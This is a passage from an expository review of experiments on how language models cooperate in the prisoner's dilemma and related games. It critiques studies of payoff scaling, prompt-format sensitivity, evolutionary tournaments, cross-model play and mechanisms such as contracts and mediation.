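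This prediction assumes that the player cares only about the stated payoffs. A player might also value the act of cooperating at 3 points. In a single round with the payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, this player cooperates, because cooperating is worth 4 + 3 = 7 points against a cooperator, where defecting is worth 6, and 1 + 3 = 4 against a defector, where defecting is worth 2. If we multiply the payoffs by ten, the same player defects, because cooperating is worth 43 points against a cooperator, where defecting is worth 60, and 13 against a defector, where defecting is worth 20. A player who cares about its partner's points would still pass the test, because those points grow by the same factor.

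The prediction also assumes that the player doesn't make random mistakes. In the quantal response model, for instance, a player chooses almost at random when payoffs are tiny. So a failed test shows that a model isn't responding to payoffs as the standard theory assumes, but it doesn't show why.

### One game at ten scales

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced software for finding biases in how language models play games. A researcher describes the game, the models, the language of the prompt and the players' personalities in a configuration file. The software fills in a prompt template, runs the rounds and records the moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended the software with a version of the prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs researchers can rescale.

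Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this version for a large invariance test, which the journal *Interface Focus* has accepted. The prompt tells each player that it and another player have been arrested and are in separate cells. Both choose Option A or Option B in each of ten rounds, a number they know in advance. The payoffs are penalties, so lower numbers are better:

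| Your penalty | The other cooperates (Option B) | The other defects (Option A) |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate (Option B) | 2 | 10 |
| You defect (Option A) | 0 | 6 |

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The smallest factor gives penalties of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and the largest gives 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000.

Each of five models played against copies of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each player's prompt included one line describing it as either cooperative or selfish, but did not include the other player's description. Ten repeats of every combination gave 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Each model's 40,000 answers used about 80,000 tokens, or two per move, so the models chose without writing out any reasoning. Models that reason first might respond differently.

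The table gives cooperation rates in percent for seven of the ten scales. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
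| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| Average of the five | 47.7 | 50.9 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 15.4 |

Part of each range is due to chance, because ten measured rates would differ somewhat even if the true rate never changed. Judging by the error margins, chance alone would give Claude Haiku 4.5 a range of about 4 or 5 points. Han and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the model's actual range by shuffling the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. Only about one shuffle in 400 produced a range as large, so the model's sensitivity to scale is probably real, though small in this average.

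Grok 4.20's range of 64 points is far larger than chance would produce. The change was already present in the first round, before the players had any history to respond to, so it came from the prompt. The size of the stakes does not easily explain it. A player who likes cooperating for its own sake should cooperate most when the penalties are tiny, but Grok cooperated least. A player who makes random mistakes should cooperate about half the time at the smallest scale, but Grok did so only 27% of the time. A fixed bias towards Option A, perhaps from the crime story, would fit the low rates at small scales, but not the fall from 88% at scale 10 to 65% at scale 100 and the return to 87% at scale 1,000. The rate fell and then partly or fully recovered in all five languages, which suggests that Grok was responding to the particular numbers in the prompt.

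### Why the average describes no model

The five models' average cooperation rate ranges from 47.7% at scale 0.01 to 63.1% at scale 0.25, a difference of 15.4 points. Grok accounts for 10.8 of those points, GPT-5.4 Nano for 4.1 and Gemini for 1.6. Claude and Qwen cooperated slightly less at scale 0.25, which together reduces the difference by about 1 point. The average therefore doesn't show how a typical model behaves. It understates the change in Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano, overstates it in Gemini, and has the wrong direction for Claude and Qwen. Running more games would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't describe any of the models better.

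Han and colleagues make this point about models, but it also applies to languages. Claude's range is small because it averages languages in which the cooperation rate moved in opposite directions. Between scales 0.01 and 1, the rate fell from 65% to 37% in French and rose from 35% to 51% in Arabic. With only 40 games at each scale in each language, chance produces wider ranges than in the averages, but not a drop as large as the 28 points in French. Grok's rate in English changed much more, from 14% at the smallest scale to almost 100% at scales 10 and 1,000.

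Older models were also sensitive to language. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) used FAIRGAME with the same unscaled penalties. Pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet players told to be cooperative received the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the four models across languages. These models are obsolete, and the model names may be unreliable because the paper's methods list Gemini 1.5 where its results list Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

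### Players told to be selfish

Telling a player to be cooperative should raise its cooperation rate, and telling it to be selfish should lower it. The table shows the cooperation rate of players told to be cooperative minus that of players told to be selfish, in percentage points. The first column covers the two scales at which no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1. The last row shows a sixth model, which Han and colleagues report in their supplement because its provider labels it a preview and might replace it.

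| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

At the smallest payoff scales, all five main models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scales, the instruction made Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperate less and made little difference to GPT-5.4 Nano, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more. The sixth model, also a Gemini model, cooperated less at every scale when told to be selfish.

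The story in the prompt may explain part of these results. A prisoner can cooperate with a partner by staying silent or with the police by confessing, and the options have neutral names that don't show which kind of cooperation is meant. Han and colleagues think this ambiguity is the most likely reason for the results of Qwen and Grok. The ambiguity doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 switched between scales 0.1 and 0.25, since the story was the same at both.

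The switch also shows that an overall cooperation rate can hide large differences. Claude's overall rate barely changed between those two scales, from 37.9% to 37.1%, because its rate when told to be cooperative rose from 26% to 47% while its rate when told to be selfish fell from 50% to 27%. Qwen's overall rate of 44% is the average of 7% for players told to be cooperative and 80% for players told to be selfish. Every player in the main experiment received one of these two instructions, so the results don't show how the models play without one.

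### Penalties, goals and number formats

Models might also misunderstand payoffs stated as penalties. If a model treated the penalties as points to collect, Option B would look better whatever the other player did, offering 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. The model would choose it every time, and the researchers would count the model as a perfect cooperator. Grok cooperated almost 100% of the time in English at two of the scales, so it must have cooperated in nearly all the last rounds, where cooperating only adds to a player's own penalty. That could be generosity, but it could also be this mistake. Han and colleagues checked that the software assigned the penalties correctly, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the models understood the game. Quizzing models about the rules, as Fontana and colleagues did, would help test this, as would a version of the game with rewards.

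The Arabic and Chinese prompts make the mistake more likely. They state penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward, a flaw in the original FAIRGAME templates that the researchers kept so that their results would be comparable. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated least in these two languages, whereas following the wording literally should have raised cooperation, so the flaw probably doesn't explain most of the results. But because of it, a difference between, say, Chinese and French can't be attributed to language alone. Comparing scales within one language is safer, because the wording stays the same.

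Rescaling also changes how the numbers are written. A penalty of 0.02 has a decimal point and a penalty of 2,000 has extra digits, and a model splits them into tokens differently. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite penalties with three decimal places instead of two, its cooperation rate changed by about 1 point. Moving from scale 0.1 to scale 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by almost 10 points, so trailing zeros are not the main cause of the scaling effect for this model. The test doesn't cover Grok, where the effect is largest, or numbers written as words or in scientific notation.

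Another explanation is that the crime story and the personality line influence the models more at small scales, because they stay the same while the numbers shrink. This fits Qwen, whose reversed response to the personality line was strongest at small scales. It doesn't fit Claude, for which the line had about equally strong but opposite effects at the smallest and largest scales. The results also don't look like people's response to higher stakes, which is usually modest and appears when the sums are large compared with their income. In the models, much of the change happened at or below scale 1. The experiment gives strong evidence that some models fail the invariance test, but very little about why.

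### The same persona in three formats

Researchers choose the payoff scale and other details without expecting them to matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that anyone who uses language models to simulate groups of people should first do a robustness audit, which means varying such details before drawing conclusions. They report fuller results in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

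Copies of a model played each other in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with 30 matches for each version of the prompt. The prompt described the player as a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. The researchers wrote this description, or persona, as plain sentences, a bulleted list and a small table. In separate tests, they varied the game instructions and how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

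The table shows changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points. For the instructions and the history, it gives the largest difference between any two versions.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences to list (persona) | −77.7 | −75.2 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| List to table (persona) | +63.3 | +74.0 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Sentences to table (persona) | −14.3 | −1.2 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
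| Game instructions | 3.3 | 19.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of history | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the persona was written in sentences, 23% when it was a list and 97% when it was a table. The list and the table use almost the same words, so layout is probably why GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played differently with the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the same way with the list and the table but cooperated much more with the sentences, which are worded slightly differently, so wording may have mattered more than layout for Gemini. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly responded to any of these changes.

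The changes to the game instructions are a less pure test. One version describes the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, which adds a moral judgement that a player might reasonably take into account. Another calls cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier", which is wrong for this game because a defector is sure of at least 1 point, while a cooperator may get nothing. A model that changed its play in response would be acting on false information in the prompt, so the change would not show that it had failed to recognize the same game in different words.

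The moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19 points over the neutral one, so the neutral rate was at most 81%. But in the persona test, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the same plain persona and a standard description of the same game. This gap of at least 17 points is probably due to the different wording of the instructions in the two tests, and it is almost as large as the effect the researchers were testing.

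Changing how the history looked had the smallest effects. The researchers presented it as a table or in sentences, with or without a summary of points and cooperation rates. Only GPT-5.2's difference of 6 points was clearly more than chance. Gemini's matches varied so much that its difference of 14 points could be chance, as could its difference of 9 points when the instructions changed.

### Sensitivity that depends on the opponent

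Ye and colleagues also ran the persona test against four scripted opponents, which played tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and random moves. Changing the sentences to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against the scripts, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. The change also had a larger effect on Claude and Gemini when they played copies of themselves. The researchers conclude that interaction can amplify a small difference, since each player's defections give the other a reason to defect.

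The table format shows that testing a model only against copies of itself can also hide a difference between prompts. When copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in at least 97% of rounds whether the prompt used sentences or a table. Against the scripts, the same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 59 percentage points. The earlier paper by Ye and colleagues reports that against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the sentences. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the sentences and defected in practically every round with the table.

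The prompts also described the opponent differently, which makes the comparison between copies and scripts harder to interpret. A model playing a script read that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while a model playing a copy read that its opponent was another model with the same type of prompt. The first description encourages a player to test whether it can defect without punishment, and the second gives it a reason to expect cooperation in return. Some of the effect attributed to interaction may therefore come from these descriptions.

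### Is a cooperation rate a trait?

These experiments suggest that language models have no stable tendency to cooperate, so a cooperation rate reflects the prompt as much as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both studies, cooperated in about 42% of rounds in the game with prisoners and penalties, at every payoff scale tested. In the game with points, it cooperated in at least 78% of rounds with one persona format and at most 22% with another.

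The alternative is to treat the rate as a trait that holds for a stated range of prompts. This is useful only if some results are stable, and some are. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four scales, its rates differed from the first results by less than 4 points, so the same prompt gives nearly the same rate, at least for this model. Some comparisons between models are also stable across scales. Gemini cooperated more than GPT-5.4 Nano, and GPT-5.4 Nano more than Claude, at all ten scales. Grok, however, went from last place at scale 0.01 to first at scale 2. The order of the other three can also change with the language. In Chinese at scale 1, Claude cooperated in 69% of rounds and GPT-5.4 Nano in 49%.

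The second view seems better supported, but it requires researchers to show that a trait exists over the range in question and to distinguish responses to a prompt's content from responses to its layout. If a model cooperates more when the prompt mentions fairness, that response may be part of its character and worth reporting. But a 74-point rise in cooperation when a list becomes a table is an effect of layout, and averaging over more layouts would only produce another number that doesn't describe the model's play in any actual match.

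Ye and colleagues agree that all experiments are sensitive to details, including experiments with people, but they point out that other fields have developed routine checks for this, while research on simulated groups mostly has not. Cost is less of an obstacle to such checks for simple games. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, and the 2,000 games they ran cost between about $4 and $67 per model.

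### What a sound report would include

Readers need the full prompt, including the payoffs, any persona and what the model was told about its opponent. They also need the exact model version and the test dates, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. Papers should report results separately for each model and prompt version, with error margins, before averaging them. The lowest and highest rates are more informative than the mean.

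At a minimum, researchers should test several payoff scales, two or more layouts with identical wording, and a version with no persona. Testing one version with rewards and another with penalties would show whether a model confuses the two. Han and colleagues also propose a version without numbers, which describes each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome". If the cooperation rate under that prompt differed from the rate at every scale, the presence of numbers would be affecting play. Reports should also give the share of unreadable answers for each version, because the parsers in both studies record those answers as defection by default.

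Researchers should also decide in advance how large a change would overturn their conclusion. Ye and colleagues include this step in their "audit card". The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test, says which should be irrelevant, and sets a tolerance before seeing the results. The researcher then classifies the claim as robust, valid only under some conditions, dependent on the implementation, or undecided. Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with its own copy, and classified it as dependent on the implementation because of the persona formats.

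## Models playing other models

Most of the experiments so far paired a model with a script or with a copy of itself. In *cross-play*, different models play each other, and in a tournament every player meets every other. A model's opponents adapt to its moves as it adapts to theirs, so its results depend on who else takes part. This makes the results harder to interpret than those against scripts, but they are closer to what would happen if models from different companies dealt with one another on people's behalf.

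### How the population decides which rule wins

Suppose a large population contains only players who follow tit-for-tat and players who always defect, and they meet at random. The payoffs are Axelrod's (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The table gives the average points per match.

| Chance of another round | Two tit-for-tat players, each | Always defect against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat against always defect | Two permanent defectors, each |
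|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

At a 90% chance of another round, tit-for-tat earns more than always defect once it makes up about 6% of the population, because the 30 points it earns from meeting another reciprocator outweigh many small losses to defectors. The threshold rises to 20% at a 75% chance, and at 25% always defect earns more in every mix. The winning rule therefore depends on match length as well as on the other entrants.

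With these payoffs, the thresholds from the opening section are again 0.5 for grim trigger and two thirds for tit-for-tat, so cooperation can be stable at 90% and 75% but not at 25%.

### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used these payoffs and ending chances in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* to compare models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran seven tournaments of five phases each. In most of them, the first phase had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten scripts and two language models. Every player met every other, for 276 matches per phase. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and the recent history. The models had to give a short explanation and then a move. They made almost 32,000 decisions.

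After each phase, the more successful strategies gained copies and the less successful ones lost them, according to the rule

new copies = current copies × (strategy's points per move / average across strategies)².

The software rounded the result and adjusted the total back to its original size.

All five models were small, and newer ones have since replaced them. The "basic" models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

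| Tournament | Chance of another round | Google model | OpenAI model | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 90% | 63.1 | 80.9 | |
| Basic models | 75% | 47.3 | 80.2 | |
| Advanced models | 90% | 85.2 | 87.6 | |
| Advanced models | 75% | 76.8 | 87.1 | |
| Advanced models | 25% | 2.2 | 95.7 | |
| Advanced models, random player added each phase | 90% | 84.4 | 87.3 | |
| Three models, one adaptive script and a random player | 90% | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

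Only one of the seven tournaments was below the threshold. There, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 4 points on average, and one who always defects earns 5.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, which is the better strategy in theory. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated more than it had in the longer games.

The other six tournaments are weaker evidence of whether the models understood the horizon. Both Google models cooperated less when the chance of another round fell from 90% to 75%, and Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this as a sign of strategic adjustment. But 75% is still above both thresholds, so in theory the models had no reason to cooperate less. At 75%, cooperating with grim trigger earns 12 points, compared with 8 for defecting.

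### What survival shows

In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16. The only other survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move. GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, so its rate of 95.7% comes from only 194 decisions.

None of the ten scripts always defected. Gemini filled that role, and a one-line program that always defects would probably have done about as well. Gemini's success also left the population worse off. Once everyone opened with a defection, players earned about 1 point per move, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation.

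The average scores don't reflect this. Over the tournament, Gemini earned 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini earned 2.17. The averages are probably this close because GPT-4o mini's stops at a point when many cooperators were still present, whereas Gemini's includes the later phases, when most of its remaining opponents were defectors.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also point out that the models survived all the other tournaments, but survival was easy. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. With the advanced models and a 75% chance of another round, no strategy scored far enough from the average to gain or lose a copy in any phase, and even the player that moved at random kept both its copies. The researchers call this chance of continuing an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding to whole copies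 may alone explain the stability. They also ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies at the end could easily be luck.

### Similar cooperation rates, different responses

The researchers also calculated how often each player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They call this profile a strategic fingerprint. The table shows the results of the last tournament, in percent. The Bayesian script estimates which of four simple rules its opponent is following and plays the best reply.

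| Player | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Bayesian script | 99.6 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 3.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini cooperated at almost the same rate, 95.8% and 95.7%. They differed in how readily they returned to cooperation after a defection, though defections were uncommon in this group. Of the three models, Claude was the most forgiving and Gemini the least. Claude ended with five copies, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain the order.

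Gemini cooperated more here than in any other tournament, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it recognised its opponents as more than simple programs. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that Gemini kept the same strategy but faced opponents who seldom defected. In the ordinary tournament with the same ending chance, it had cooperated in 99.2% of rounds after mutual cooperation and rarely after any defection. A player like that cooperates more when its opponents seldom defect. The standard prompt also contained no information about what kind of opponent Gemini faced.

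The written explanations give some evidence about why the models differed. In the tournament with the shortest matches, nearly all the sampled explanations from Gemini referred to the length of the game. Gemini made one of its rare cooperative moves after miscalculating that the match would last four rounds, when the true average was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning produced the move, which is plausible for that decision. They also argue that changing the chance that a match ends makes memorised advice of little use. That seems too strong, because textbooks on these games discuss how cooperation depends on the chance of another round, often with the same payoffs.

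### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso collected a much larger data set on more recent models, with 51,906 trials from 25 models and 38 games, ranging from auctions to the prisoner's dilemma. In coordination games, where players do well by making matching or compatible choices, the models' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

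Affonso compares the spreads with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for coordination and about 0.52 for cooperation, calculated from the published rates. The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because two players choosing at random between two options match half the time, which gives coordination scores a higher baseline. The paper's headline figure, a "48-fold" divergence in cooperation, depends heavily on how close the lowest rate is to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated in 3% of rounds instead of 1.5%, the ratio would have been 24. The difference of 70 percentage points is a more stable measure.

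The cooperation rate is an average over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the version the paper calls harsh, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 7 points and the other gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 3.5 points a round, more than they would get from mutual cooperation, so a low cooperation rate in that game doesn't necessarily mean the players failed to cooperate.

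The models also didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly small, played one another, copies of themselves and scripts, with five trials for each combination. The other nine, which the paper calls frontier models, played only scripts, with one trial each. These nine, which include Claude Opus 4.6, account for under 8% of the trials. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Developer | Models that played each other and scripts | Models that played only scripts |
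|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8 (with thinking: 39.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; 2.5 Flash: 28.5 (with thinking: 26.5); 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |
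| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | |

The difference in opponents affects some comparisons. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's opponent. If Haiku had kept its own reciprocation and forgiveness rates but had seen cooperation as often as Opus did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap between the two models. Haiku partly caused the lower cooperation it saw, because scripts such as tit-for-tat punished its defections. Different opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

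### Changes between generations

According to Affonso, cooperation fell steadily across generations of OpenAI models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, and rose across generations of Google models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI sequence mixes two model sizes, but cooperation also fell within each size, from 50% to 38% to 6% for the Mini models and from 15% to under 2% for the Nano models.

OpenAI's larger models don't follow this trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 54% of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23% and GPT-5.4 in 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to Google's rise. It cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which is more than chance is likely to produce with these samples. So the data support Affonso's warning that a new version may play very differently from the old one, but they don't show a lasting trend for either company.

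The paper overstates how much more defection a company would see if it replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini. It says the newer model defects 33 times as often, but that figure compares cooperation rates, and is for a different model, GPT-5 Nano. Switching to GPT-5 Mini would raise the defection rate from about 50% to 94%, which is not quite double.

Letting a model think before answering made little difference to cooperation. The versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking were within one point of each other, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash were within two.

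### The last round

The table gives cooperation rates in percent for the first round and the last two, in games whose length the models knew.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
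| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 57% of its matches. Its opponents included permanent defectors, which it had good reason to punish, so the other 43% shouldn't all be read as defections against cooperative partners. The comparison with round 9 is more informative, and it shows no drop in cooperation. Opus 4.6 seems to have kept following its usual reciprocal rule as if another round were coming. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its matches.

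Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, partly because their explanations mention fairness even in the last round, but he acknowledges that they may simply not be applying backward induction. The Claude models don't all share one style, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate almost halved in the last round. The sudden last-round defection isn't unique to Google's models either, since GPT-4.1 did almost the same thing.

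### Four types of reciprocity

Affonso's main text has four reciprocity types, including the strict reciprocators and grudge-holders described earlier. The supplement adds two intermediate types for models with weaker reciprocity.

| Type | Example | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
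| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The paper doesn't apply its own cut-offs consistently. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5% of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved most strangely, cooperating more after a defection than after cooperation. Georgousis and colleagues had found that it cooperated steadily with its own copies, but they called the options "cooperate" and "defect", whereas Affonso used neutral letters. Judging from his supplement, a letter could also stand for cooperation in one round and defection in the next. If the history in the prompt kept the old letters, a model that copied its opponent's last letter would sometimes have answered cooperation with defection. That might explain Llama's pattern, though most of the other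 models reciprocated clearly.

### Does the developer explain the differences?

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The table he cites lists averages by developer and doesn't compare these factors. Three of its averages also don't match the individual results. It gives 55.2% for Anthropic, 28.3% for OpenAI and 32.2% for Google, but averaging the results for each company's models gives 60.2%, 29.6% and 35.3%.

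In a rough test that counts each model as one observation, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation rates. Randomly assigned developer labels would account for 25% on average, because there are seven developers for only 25 models, and three developers have just one model each. Experimental group alone accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% by chance. The groups differ in both the kind of model and the opponents, so the data can't show which matters more.

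Most of the developer effect comes from Anthropic. Without its six models, the developer accounts for 11% of the remaining variance, less than random labels typically would. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that either company made a model does little to help predict how it will play. In their written reasoning, too, models from the same company resembled one another more than they resembled other companies' models, but this difference disappeared when Affonso removed Anthropic's models.

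The results do support a narrower claim, that among the nine models that played only scripts, all four Claude models cooperated more than all five from OpenAI and Google. The comparison is fair because these models faced the same types of opponent, but the Claude models are closely related, so their results are not independent evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in a different group, where it cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

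### Changing the game instead of the model

If cooperation varies this much between versions of a model, it may be safer to change the rules under which models interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which players profit by slightly undercutting each other's prices.

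The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. When they played a game only once, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. This included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which opened every repeated game in Affonso's data with cooperation. It may have cooperated there because more rounds would follow, but the two studies also used different prompts.

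The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- *Repetition* keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round.
- *Reputation* gives each player new partners every round and shows it what they did before. A fuller version also shows what their earlier partners did.
- *Mediation* lets players hand their move to a third party whose rule is public.
- *Contracts* let players agree on payments that depend on how each of them acts.

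The last two work even in a game played once. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. A player who delegates then gets 2 points if the other does too, and never gets less than by defecting. A contract could instead require a player who defects on a cooperator to give that partner 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point and cooperating 2. Against a defector, cooperating would earn 0 + 2 = 2 points and defecting 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

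The models had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, and they voted on which one to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation between rational players, provided that in games with further rounds, the chance of another round is high enough. In practice, the effects of these mechanisms differed widely. The table shows players' earnings on a scale from 0%, what they would earn if everyone defected, to 100%, what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

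| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repetition did much less to support cooperation when partners changed, even though the models could see how a new partner had behaved. In the reputation games, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Adding more information about earlier partners lowered average cooperation further, perhaps because the models handled the longer history badly. A model that reciprocates reliably in a long match may therefore do much less to reward partners for treating others well.

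The models looked more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often defected in the first round even when they knew they would probably keep the same partners. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because it is simple, or because it appears often in training data.

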